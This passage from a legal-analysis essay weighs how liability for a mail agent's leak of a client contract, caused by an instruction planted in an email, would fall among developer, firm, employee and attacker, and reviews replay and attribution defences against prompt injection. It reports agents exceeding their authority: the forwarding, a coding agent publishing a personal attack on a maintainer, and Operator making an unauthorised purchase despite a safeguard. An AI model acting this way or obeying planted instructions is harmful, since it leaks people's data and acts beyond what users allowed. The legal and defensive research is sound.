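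If the log connects the step to the objective but nobody authorised the step, Yao applies the control test from the law of independent contractors. Someone who tells a worker what to do and how to do it is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who specifies only the result has hired a contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. A user who gives an agent a broad goal has specified only the result. Nobody can sue the agent, so Yao moves the liability to the developer or deployer that gave it such unrestricted powers.

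In Yao's example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to what he wanted, so agreeing to it still counts as collaborative planning. The main question is why the agent could make such a commitment without asking him.

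A step is drift if nothing connects it to the objective, or if the agent has adopted a new final aim that it never put to a person. Here Yao borrows the rule about the delivery driver. An employer remains liable for a detour, which is a minor deviation from the job, but not for a frolic, which is a departure so large that the employee is acting on their own account. When an agent goes on a frolic, Yao holds the developer strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, for designing a system that could abandon the shared plan without a check.

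### Whose task was the forwarding?

The employee gave the agent an objective, and the firm let it send mail, so the forwarding fell within the agent's permissions. The forwarding affected a third party, and nobody confirmed it or could undo it. The classification therefore depends on whether the forwarding was a means to the employee's objective.

Sending a client's contract to a stranger served the stranger's aim and no goal of the employee or the firm, and the agent never raised that aim with anyone at the firm. Under Yao's wording this looks like drift, which makes the developer liable. But the employee asked the agent to "deal with whatever needs doing", and the log might show that it found a request in the inbox and complied. Forwarding the contract would then be a terrible means to an authorised end, like the Davos sponsorship, and the firm could share the liability because it let the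 agent send mail without confirmation.

The drift reading also has the odd consequence that a more careful request strengthens the case against holding the firm responsible, even though the approval step is still missing. If the employee had asked only for a summary of unread mail, the forwarding would have been even more clearly outside the task.

Yao's analysis of another incident suggests a solution. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Yao divides the incident into three stages: an authorised delegation, a drift into hostile writing, and a publication without review, which again raises the question of design. The mail case can be divided the same way. The agent was authorised to read the inbox, drifted when it adopted the stranger's aim, and then sent mail that the firm had chosen not to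 check. This suggests that the developer is responsible for the drift and the firm for the sending.

Yao also deals with users who switch off confirmation. If the system offers a meaningful review and a user knowingly chooses an autonomous mode, the log records that choice, which may increase the user's share of the fault. The choice does not excuse a design that treats a general permission to send replies as permission for anything. The firm could therefore be at fault for removing the approval step, but that would not relieve the developer of responsibility.

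Yao wrote about agents that change their own goals, and the frolic analogy fits badly when a stranger deceives the agent instead. Suppose the stranger had written to a human clerk, who carelessly sent the contract, believing it was routine business. The clerk would have been doing the firm's work badly, not pursuing a private purpose, and the firm would normally be liable. The closest human comparison points to the firm, while the rule Yao draws from employment law points to the developer.

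Like the Restatements' risk rule, the approach doesn't depend on what the message's writer intended. The log would show the same sequence of steps if an old line from an honest supplier had triggered the forwarding.

### A graph of culpability

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look for responsibility more in the choices people built into the agent than in the boundaries of its task. They call their method a "permeable legal fiction". They propose treating an agent as if it had purposes and foresight, but only to trace responsibility to the people who shaped it. A corporation, by contrast, is an opaque fiction, because the law treats it as a person who can shield the people behind it from a victim.

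In one method, an agent's goals, such as the reward its developer trained it to pursue, are evidence of intent. Its ability to predict outcomes, along with any warnings in its logs, are evidence of what its developer could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of care. These findings go into a graph whose nodes are people, organisations and AI agents. Each arrow represents an influence and is labelled with its type, such as a prompt or a design choice, and its weight, such as heavy, moderate or light.

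In their worked example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Suppose the developer had rewarded speed above legal compliance, its own tests had shown the agent choosing to copy such material, and its only safeguard was a list of banned sites that was easy to evade. The developer's arrow is then heavy, and the innocent user's is light. If the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access controls, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

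The causal link from the main agent to the agents it launched carries no blame of its own. Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a developer builds a high-risk agent, the agent's later acts cannot break the chain of liability, since they are "the very materialization of the risk the developer created". Their argument applies the Restatements' risk rule to the agent's own acts, and it too holds only if a court has first found that the developer took an unreasonable risk. They accept that a developer is not at fault for behaviour that it could not reasonably have predicted and that weak safeguards did not make possible.

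A graph of the mail case would have arrows to the agent from the developer, the firm, the employee and the stranger. The stranger's arrow would be heavy and the employee's light. The developer's would depend on what its tests had revealed about planted instructions and whether it could feasibly have supplied a more resistant model. The firm's would probably be heavy. Mukherjee and Chang offer a precedent in a lawsuit over tenant-scoring software, where they give the landlord its own arrow because choosing a flawed tool was a separate careless act from designing one.

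The materialisation argument therefore applies to the firm too, since an approval step exists partly to prevent such leaks. It shows that neither company can avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them as a defendant.

### What the firm knew

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) bases responsibility on how freely the deployer relied on the agent and how much the deployer knew. Herbosch regards agents as tools under current law and thinks most of the problems they raise are familiar. On this account, a deployer must choose an agent that suits the job and supervise it sensibly. If supervision is impossible, the question is whether it was reasonable to use the agent at all, or to keep using it.

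The more a deployer knows about a system, the greater its duty. A deployer with thorough warnings about a fairly simple system, and the expertise to judge it, should face something close to strict liability. Nobody can foresee everything a self-driving car might do, so its owner deserves a looser standard. A mail agent falls between these cases. The firm deploying it can't know how the model will react to a given message, but it doesn't need to know that to understand a warning not to let the agent send confidential papers unchecked.

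Herbosch limits the duty with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the firm's agent sends 10,000 messages a year and approving each one takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, at 30 euros an hour. Approval then costs 2,500 euros a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that a message like the stranger's arrives, our invented replay rates imply a 3% yearly chance of a leak without approval and 0.1% with it. Avoiding a loss of 100,000 euros in 2.9% of years is worth 2,900 euros a year, so omitting the step was careless by a small margin.

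If the firm instead required approval only for the 1,000 messages a year that carry attachments to outsiders, the checks would cost 250 euros and would have caught the contract just as well, which leaves the firm with little excuse. This might even work better, because people stop paying attention to constant warnings, a problem Herbosch discusses as alert fatigue.

Herbosch argues that developers should be strictly liable, with two exceptions. The first is harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision. The second is harm from agents whose benefits go largely to outsiders, where society should bear part of the cost, for example through compulsory insurance. Under the first exception, responsibility shifts towards the firm if the developer clearly warned about planted instructions and the firm switched off approval anyway. Without any warning, most of the responsibility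 stays with the developer.

| Account | What decides the matter | The firm | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao, if the forwarding was drift | Whether the step belonged to the authorised task | Liable at most for its own carelessness | Strictly liable for a defective design |
| Yao, if it was an unauthorised means | Who controlled the method and left out confirmation | May be liable | May be liable |
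| Mukherjee and Chang | What risks each party's choices built in | Probably a heavy arrow | Heavy if it ignored a known or discoverable weakness |
| Herbosch | How informed the firm was | More responsible the more it knew | Strictly liable, unless the firm made an informed choice |

All three accounts would probably not hold the employee responsible, since the employee did not choose the agent or its permissions. They disagree most about a firm that knew little and a developer that was careful. Mukherjee and Chang would not blame that developer at all. Herbosch would still make it pay, and so would Yao if the forwarding counted as drift.

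### An agent that is not a person

An employer is vicariously liable for the wrongs of an employee, who is a legal person. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the firm would be vicariously liable. Herbosch calls discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents "misplaced" for this reason. Mukherjee and Chang add that a legal relationship of agency requires two persons, one of whom consents to act for the other and owes the other duties of loyalty.

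Yao replies that the argument borrows the old doctrines because they show which facts matter (control, authorisation, reliance and departure from the task), and that it does not treat AI systems as colleagues in the legal sense. This answers the objection as far as sorting the evidence goes. But when a human employee departs from the task, the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao has to find another defendant, and the choice of strict product liability needs a justification that employment law doesn't provide.

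Strict liability may also be of little use to the client, who lost only money. Herbosch notes that American product liability consistently excludes purely economic loss. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product at all, although Herbosch expects them to accept that agents are. If a court classified the forwarding as drift, the client could win on responsibility and still recover nothing under strict liability.

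### Who writes the log

Classification based on logs favours whoever designed them. Yao concedes that the developer or deployer most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence. The remedy is to make good logs part of the duty of care. Whoever controls the system's recording should keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If logs are missing or self-serving, a court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. It may also shift the burden of proof to that party. This goes further than the English principle in *Keefe*, under which the court only reads the claimant's evidence more generously.

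Herbosch reaches a similar result by milder means. Companies that keep no records will struggle to show that they took care. Reversing the burden of proof, as the European Union once proposed, would give them another reason to keep records.

An adverse inference works well against a firm that kept no log, but less well against one whose log is complete but misleading. Yao's test relies on subgoals that the agent itself declares. If one agent records that it is forwarding a contract to clear a request from the inbox, and another forwards the same contract without comment, only the first log links the employee's objective to the harm, though both agents did the same thing. The stated reason may also not be the one that produced the action, and if a stranger makes a message look like routine business, the agent's notes will probably describe it that way. The permissions and approval settings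 are better evidence, because people chose them.

Mukherjee and Chang face a related problem, since a developer that tests its model thoroughly creates documents that will later count against it. They would treat developers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, and treat a failure to test as strong evidence of carelessness. This removes most of the advantage of not testing, although a claimant would need an expert to say what the missing tests would have found.

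### Authority and cause

Authority is a reason for holding someone liable, but it doesn't show that they contributed to the harm. Suppose the firm had a written policy allowing the agent to send any document to anyone, but nobody had loaded it into the agent's instructions. The policy would be evidence that the firm had authorised the forwarding, yet deleting it would not change what the agent did in a replay. The employee, by contrast, authorised no leak but made one three times as likely as it would have been with a narrower request.

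The graph can mislead in the same way. Mukherjee and Chang intend an arrow's weight to express how much that link mattered to the harm, but they derive it from purpose, foresight and care. Suppose the firm had no approval step, but a careful employee would have approved the stranger's email anyway. The missing step made no difference, yet its arrow would still be heavy because the omission looks like a serious failure. They acknowledge in a footnote that their framework does not address factual causation, which a claimant must prove separately.

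Yao could make a similar concession without weakening the argument much. The log shows when the agent left the task and who could have stopped it, which helps a court decide whose conduct to correct before it asks what would have happened otherwise. The same evidence also helps the court divide the loss, because American courts consider each party's conduct as well as the strength of its causal connection with the harm. A firm that knowingly gave an agent unchecked access to clients' papers should bear more of the loss than one that nobody had warned. How much more is unsettled, because Yao gives no percentages, and Mukherjee and Chang leave the weights to the judge or jury.

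## The case for fixed liability rules in place of causal shares

Neither the causal tests nor the accounts based on authority determine how a court should divide the 100,000 euros, so some lawyers and legislators want the law to settle in advance who pays the victim. The companies could then argue about shares among themselves if they chose to.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority discussed this idea with more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. Its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) separates two difficulties with shares. Even with all the facts, it might be unclear how much blame each party deserves, and cost, delay or trade secrets may prevent anyone from finding those facts. One suggestion was to make a single company pay the victim first, then let it recover what it can from the others.

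### When the stranger cannot pay

Someone who plants an instruction in an email has good reason to hide and may have no money if found. Suppose the client proves its case anyway, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to that person, 30% to the firm and 20% to the developer. These hypothetical shares leave out the employee, whom a court may well not find careless.

Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. The firm pays 30,000 euros, the developer pays 20,000, and the client cannot recover the stranger's 50,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect all 100,000 from the firm. The firm can then claim 20,000 from the developer, but its claim against the stranger is worthless, so it ends up paying 80,000. Some legal systems reduce the firm's burden by dividing an uncollectable share among the remaining wrongdoers in proportion to their fault. The firm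 would then pay 60,000 and the developer 40,000.

The choice of rule also affects the trial. Under several liability, each percentage point of responsibility that the firm's lawyer can shift to the stranger saves the firm 1,000 euros and costs the client the same amount. Nobody in court represents the stranger, so both companies will try to blame that person, who will never pay. Under joint and several liability, the client has no reason to care how much blame the stranger gets.

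### Liability for a crime one should have prevented

American law has a narrower rule. Under section 14 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a party who should have guarded against a crime owes the criminal's share as well as its own. If the rule covers the firm, the firm owes 80,000 euros (its own 30,000 plus the criminal's 50,000), and the developer still owes 20,000. If it also covers the developer, the client could collect up to 70,000 from the developer, but no more than 100,000 in total.

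The argument for the rule is that a careless party should not owe less because the crime it ought to have prevented was a bad one. A jury that found the theft outrageous might put 90% of the fault on the stranger, and a firm that owed only its own share would then pay at most 10,000 euros. The entry on *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) in Case Clips, an Indiana courts digest, cites decisions from Florida, Kansas and Tennessee in which courts refused to let negligent defendants reduce their liability in this way. If a court leaves the stranger out of the comparison, the firm and the developer divide the whole loss 30 to 20.

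In *Santelli*, the Indiana Supreme Court declined to adopt section 14. A customer's estate had sued the owner of business premises for failing to protect the customer from a criminal. According to Case Clips (2012), the state's appeals court had adopted the section in an earlier round of the case. The Supreme Court reasoned that Indiana's legislature had told juries to assign fault to everyone who contributed, including intentional wrongdoers absent from the trial. The legislature had also abolished joint and several liability in such suits, in exchange for letting partly careless victims recover something. Indiana also gives defendants no right to claim contribution from each other, and the court thought it incongruous to make the owner pay the criminal's share without that right.

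The court added that a jury could still assign the careless owner a larger percentage than the criminal, since the crime might never have happened without the owner's failure. But the client's recovery would then depend on the percentage a jury picks, which section 14 is meant to avoid.

The table shows how the hypothetical split works when the stranger cannot be found. The second row assumes that the two companies divide the stranger's share in proportion to their own fault.

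| Rule | Client recovers | Firm pays in the end | Developer pays in the end | Client recovers if the developer is also bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Section 14, covering the firm only | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Several liability with the stranger left out | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

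All these rules require the client to prove that somebody was careless, and all except full joint and several liability leave the client exposed to loss if a second party can't pay.

### The European Union's rule for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) does not require claimants to prove carelessness. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older products. One of the new directive's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, calls liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk" in modern production.

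The Directive counts software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage, as is the manufacturer of any defective component that made the product defective. If the product's manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that handles the product's warehousing and delivery is liable. A distributor is liable only if nobody in the Union can be identified higher up the chain and it fails to name its supplier within a month. Everyone liable for the same damage is jointly and severally liable.

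The company that sells a mail agent would be its manufacturer, and the model's developer would be the maker of a component. A firm that only uses the agent is neither. But the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so a firm that built its own agent around a bought model might qualify. A firm that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. Giving a drafting assistant the power to send mail might be such a modification if the original manufacturer had not foreseen the change and it increased the risk.

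A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Because this test applies to the product, a careful company can still be liable. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that results. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. A component maker also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

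Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive helps them in several ways:

- Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. One such breach is a lack of legally required logging.
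- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under one recital, a victim does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. In a case like the forwarded contract, the third presumption would matter most. Leaking documents to outsiders is typical of an agent that follows strangers' instructions, so the manufacturer would have to pay for the replays and show that a safe model would have done the same.

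Under Article 13 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company's liability for a defective product does not fall because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recital's example is someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is much like planting an instruction in content that an AI agent reads. The recital justifies the rule by consumer protection, not by a view about who caused the harm, so a court need not decide whether the attacker's crime superseded the defect. The company's liability can fall only if the victims, or people for whom they are responsible, were themselves at fault, for example by failing to install a security update.

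### Could the client use the Directive?

The client almost certainly can't claim under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the client if it is a company. A private individual would fail too, because the Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The client lost money because a stranger read a document that remains intact. The recitals distinguish a leak from the destruction of data, and they exclude pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from one of the kinds of damage covered.

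The variant in which the agent deletes the only signed copy of the contract comes closer to being covered, since deletion destroys data. But the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately, and a contract in a firm's mailbox is professional data. The Directive would help someone whose home assistant followed a planted message and erased the family photographs, provided that losing or restoring them cost money or national law compensates for the distress.

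So the EU's fixed rule clearly settles the stranger's share but does not cover the typical victim of an office agent. The client can still use other law, including negligence, contract and data protection rules, none of which the Directive changes. But in a negligence claim, it would not have the Directive's presumptions or the protection of Article 13.

### Colorado's division between two companies

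Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, instead requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. The fault rule, in section 6-1-1707, applies to suits for unlawful discrimination in decisions made from 1 January 2027. The section creates no new joint and several liability.

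A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If an employer uses a tool sold for scheduling shifts to reject job applicants, the employer can't shift liability to the tool's maker under this section. Contract clauses that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts are generally void, so a developer can't use its standard terms to shift its own liability to customers.

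The statute therefore fixes who can be liable and for which uses, but a court must still determine each party's percentage. It wouldn't apply to the forwarded contract, which involves no discrimination. If a similar rule did apply, it would mention only deployers and developers. Read literally, it would divide the client's whole loss between the firm and the developer in the ratio of 30 to 20 and assign nothing to the stranger. Colorado's legislators had little reason to consider this situation, since biased hiring decisions seldom involve theft by an outsider.

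### Strict liability and no-fault compensation

Several American proposals would make developers pay more directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the US administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing law is adequate. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable". Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the client is a third party to the developer.

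Other proposals are narrower. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns hacking by agents, and it would apply to both operators and developers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. Neither bill is likely to cover a leaked contract.

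The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would apply product liability to AI systems and set an order for who pays. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. In the mail case, the firm might leave the suit if the developer could pay, but remain in it if the developer went bankrupt. The client would not have to guess which company will still exist at the end of the trial. But deployers could still be liable for misuse, so the firm's missing approval step might keep it in the suit anyway.

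A no-fault scheme goes further and pays the victim from a fund, without holding anyone liable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents such schemes as one of three approaches to harm by agents, alongside ordinary tort liability and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. The attraction is speed, especially for small losses. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguard against such purchases. Determining who was at fault would cost far more than the journalist lost.

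### Contracts that move the loss

Whatever rule the law sets, companies can use contracts to change who ends up paying. Suppose the developer's terms limit its liability to the firm to 5,000 euros. The client collects 100,000 from the firm under joint and several liability, and the firm asks the developer for its 20,000 share but gets only 5,000, so the firm loses 95,000 instead of 80,000. If the terms also contain an indemnity, a promise by the firm to cover claims against the developer, the firm may end up paying even when the client sues the developer and wins.

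These terms do not bind the client, who never agreed to them. IMDA's group gave the example of Alice, whose personal assistant agent hacks a cloud provider while she sleeps. The agent's terms of use make Alice responsible for its actions, but the cloud provider is not a party to them and can sue the company that built the agent. That suit might fail, because the group thought that every company in the example might have taken reasonable care.

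The group saw contracts as an efficient way for businesses of similar strength to allocate risk, since they can negotiate a price for it. It worried about weaker parties, because if each company disclaims responsibility to the next, the risk ends up with whoever is last in the chain, who is least able to reduce it. The Future of Life Institute raises the same concern about small companies that build on other companies' models and can't test or fix them.

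Lawmakers differ on how far companies can shift liability by contract. Colorado voids many indemnities in discrimination cases. The EU Directive bars contracts from limiting what a company owes an injured person, but leaves companies fairly free to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a small software maker can agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement for a defective component.

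The client's best option may be a claim against the firm under their contract. If the firm promised to keep the document confidential, the client can sue for breach, and in many legal systems it need not prove carelessness if the promise was unconditional. The stranger's share of the fault would then hardly matter. But the same contract may limit the firm's liability, and the client may be bound by that limit.

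### Incentives, small firms and deterrence

Making one party always pay can weaken the others' reasons to take care, a problem IMDA's paper discusses as moral hazard. In the invented figures for the firm's approval step, checking only attachments sent to outsiders costs 250 euros a year and cuts the expected loss from 3,000 euros to 100. The firm gains by adding this check if it bears the loss, but if the developer always pays and can't recover anything, the firm saves 250 euros a year by leaving it out.

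A no-fault fund has the same problem if every firm pays the same fee. A fund with 1,000 members, half of them with approval steps, would pay out about 1.55 million euros a year and charge each member 1,550. A firm that added the step would reduce the payouts by 2,900 euros, but its own fee would fall by less than 3 euros.

Supporters of fixed rules have two replies. First, the fund can charge by risk, 3,000 euros without the step and 100 with it. That requires an estimate of how often agents of each kind leak documents, which is easier to make than a finding about what caused one leak. Second, a rule that the developer pays first can let it recover from a careless firm afterwards. The client already has the money by then, but recovery brings back the dispute over causal shares that the fixed rule was supposed to avoid. The dispute is now between two businesses with logs and lawyers, which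 is an improvement.

IMDA's group also heard the complaint that strict liability treats developers that invest in safety the same as those that don't. This is true of any single leak, but over time the safer developer can expect to pay less. By our figures, a developer that pays for every leak expects to pay 3,000 euros a year per customer with the original model and 200 with the more resistant one. Some members of the group responded instead that careful developers still chose to release a technology they knew to be unpredictable.

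Small deployers have a stronger complaint. Under section 14, a firm with 30% of the fault owes 80% of the loss, and a firm with five employees may not survive that. The rule may not help the client either. If the firm has only 20,000 euros, the client gets that plus the developer's 20,000, the same as under several liability. Joint and several liability would get the client the full amount, but a developer that was 20% at fault would pay 80,000 of it. Lawmakers could choose the payer by its ability to pay, as the AI LEAD Act partly does, or require insurance. Insurance seems better to me where many small firms run similar agents, because the premium also gives each firm a reason to add an approval step.

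The last worry is that open-ended liability will keep useful agents off the market. Members of IMDA's group pointed out that defective goods usually harm a limited number of people, whereas harm from agents can spread widely and unpredictably. They discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the company. Each limit would leave some victims worse off. A cap of 50,000 euros would leave our client no better off than several liability does, and limiting strict liability to consumer sales would exclude a client whose loss came from a business's agent.

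## Whether the counterfactuals can be established

The replay rates for the forwarded contract were invented. For a real agent, someone would have to measure them, because the but-for test depends on how often the agent would have sent the contract if, say, the request had been narrower. The NESS test needs similar evidence, because an investigator can find the causal laws it relies on only by experiment.

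The engineers who developed these experiments mostly wanted to debug agents or block attacks, but an expert witness could use the same methods.

### How a replay works

For the forwarded contract, an expert would do roughly the following:

1. Recover from the log everything the model received before it sent the contract (the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the employee's request, the emails and any earlier tool results), along with the model's exact version and settings.
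2. Rebuild the mailbox and other software as they were that day, in a copy that can't send real mail.
3. Run the agent with nothing changed and compare its behaviour with the log.
4. Change one input, for example by substituting the more resistant model.
5. Run both versions many times and count the leaks.
6. Report both rates with their margins of error.

The third step is easy to skip. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 intermediate states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state, and the copies always agreed with each other. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position of the random-number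 generator, and once they included it, every copy matched the original. An expert who checks only that replays agree with each other may therefore miss that they differ from the original run. However, the final result of the task was the same in every case and no language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change what an agent does.

Liu and Lu had a similar problem in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) with 71 failed runs from a simulated set of phone apps. They re-executed the code the agent had originally written. They reproduced 42 runs in full with the declared settings, and 68 when they reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches were harmless. When they compared only the final databases and the pass-or-fail verdicts, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4.

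The unchanged runs in step 5 should go through the same restart as the altered ones, since restarting an agent may itself change what it does. Canale and Soulis (2026) call this a paired placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They replay the agent's original action alongside the corrected one and attribute only the difference in outcome to the correction.

The expert must also choose which step of the run to restart from. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that restarting at an early step also redraws every later random choice, so an irrelevant early step can look like a cause. Shah's remedy is to find the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome, but so far it has been validated only on small artificial models with known answers.

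### How many runs are enough

The table assumes that the true rates are 30% with the original model and 2% with the more resistant one, and that the counts come out as close to those rates as possible. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The last column uses the bottom of the first interval and the top of the second to give a deliberately low estimate of the probability that the original model was necessary for the leak.

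| Runs of each version | Leaks, original model | Leaks, more resistant model | Pessimistic probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (11–60%) | 0 (0–28%) | 0% |
| 50 | 15 (19–44%) | 1 (0.4–10%) | 45% |
| 100 | 30 (22–40%) | 2 (0.6–7%) | 68% |
| 200 | 60 (24–37%) | 4 (0.8–5%) | 79% |

Ten runs of each model are too few to show that they differ. If the models were equally vulnerable, all three leaks would still come from the original model about one time in ten. With 50 runs each, a split as lopsided as 15 leaks to 1 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the models clearly differ. But the client has to show that the better model would have cut the rate by more than half, and 100 runs each would be safer for that.

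The employee's request needs many more runs. The narrower wording reduces the rate only from 30% to 10%, so the expert has to run each version about 500 times before the pessimistic figure passes 50%.

Engineers already work on this scale. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a software-repair agent from various points in 47 failed runs to see where its chance of success collapsed. They ran 15,576 continuations, or about 331 for each failure. They had to drop 24 of their 94 candidate runs, which they could not rebuild exactly because the runs had printed values that change every time.

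### Removing the request or the retrieved text

Some experiments leave the model unchanged and remove one of its inputs. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the user's request with a neutral task, keep the retrieved text, and run the agent again in parallel. If the same tool call appears without the request, the retrieved text was enough to produce it, and the system stops the agent. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with 629 attack cases. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 16% to 0.24%.

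MELON also raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks, about 9% of those tested. In each, the user had told the agent to carry out whatever instructions it found in an outside source. The employee who asked the mail agent to "deal with whatever needs doing" made a similar request. The agent may then make the same call with or without that request, because the request added almost nothing to the instructions in the inbox.

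*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It keeps the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and rewrites the retrieved text so that it keeps its facts but reads less like an order. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard treats the text as the cause and blocks the call. MELON tests whether the retrieved text was sufficient to produce the call without the request, while AttriGuard tests whether the text's force as an instruction was necessary for it. Across 882 attack cases, four models and five repeats, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed kinds of attack to about zero. The cases exclude those in which the user had expressly let outside text decide the action, so the results may not carry over to very broad requests.

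Both methods give good evidence about the stranger's message. An expert could run either on the forwarded contract within minutes if the log contained the inbox. Neither gives any information about the firm's approval step or the developer's training, because these stay the same in both runs.

### Tracing an action to a passage

When an inbox contains forty messages, the expert also has to find out which one influenced the agent. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for this that works with any existing language model. The method deletes random selections of passages from the input, measures how likely the model still is to produce the same statement, and estimates each passage's weight from the results. One suggested use is finding planted text.

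*CausalArmor* (2026) applies the idea to agents that are about to take a risky action. It removes one part of the input at a time to compare how much the user's request and each untrusted passage support the action. If a passage supports the action more than the request does, the system cleans it up before the agent continues.

When two strangers' messages would each have been enough to cause the harm, removing one passage at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test, because removing either message alone doesn't prevent the harm. Testing random selections of passages works better because some selections leave out both messages, so an expert who suspects redundancy should vary several passages at once.

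These scores also don't show whether anyone authorised the action. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases, such as a transfer to Alice that the user had requested, and changed only whether her account number came from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. In all 24, this harmless change made the action look more like an attack. On average it moved the score further than sending the money to someone the user had never named. They also tested AttriGuard on these cases. He and colleagues had found that it barely disturbed normal tasks, but here it blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be chance.

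An honest supplier's old email may get as high an influence score as a thief's. That is a serious fault in a security product, but not in a test of factual cause, because a court wants to know what influenced the action, and the tool's account number did influence the transfer. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a high score as evidence of wrongdoing.

### Benchmarks that ask what went wrong

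Other researchers study failures with no attacker. Typically, several agents fail at a shared task, with one planning and others browsing or writing code. A judge, usually another language model, reads the transcript and names the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 such systems in the Who&When benchmark. Their best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

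Scores have since risen a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step on 184 of these failures, and 85.4% and 80.3% on a 300-run sample from a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro were made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the outcome flipped to failure. The correct answers therefore come from an experiment, which is better than relying on a person's opinion of a transcript.

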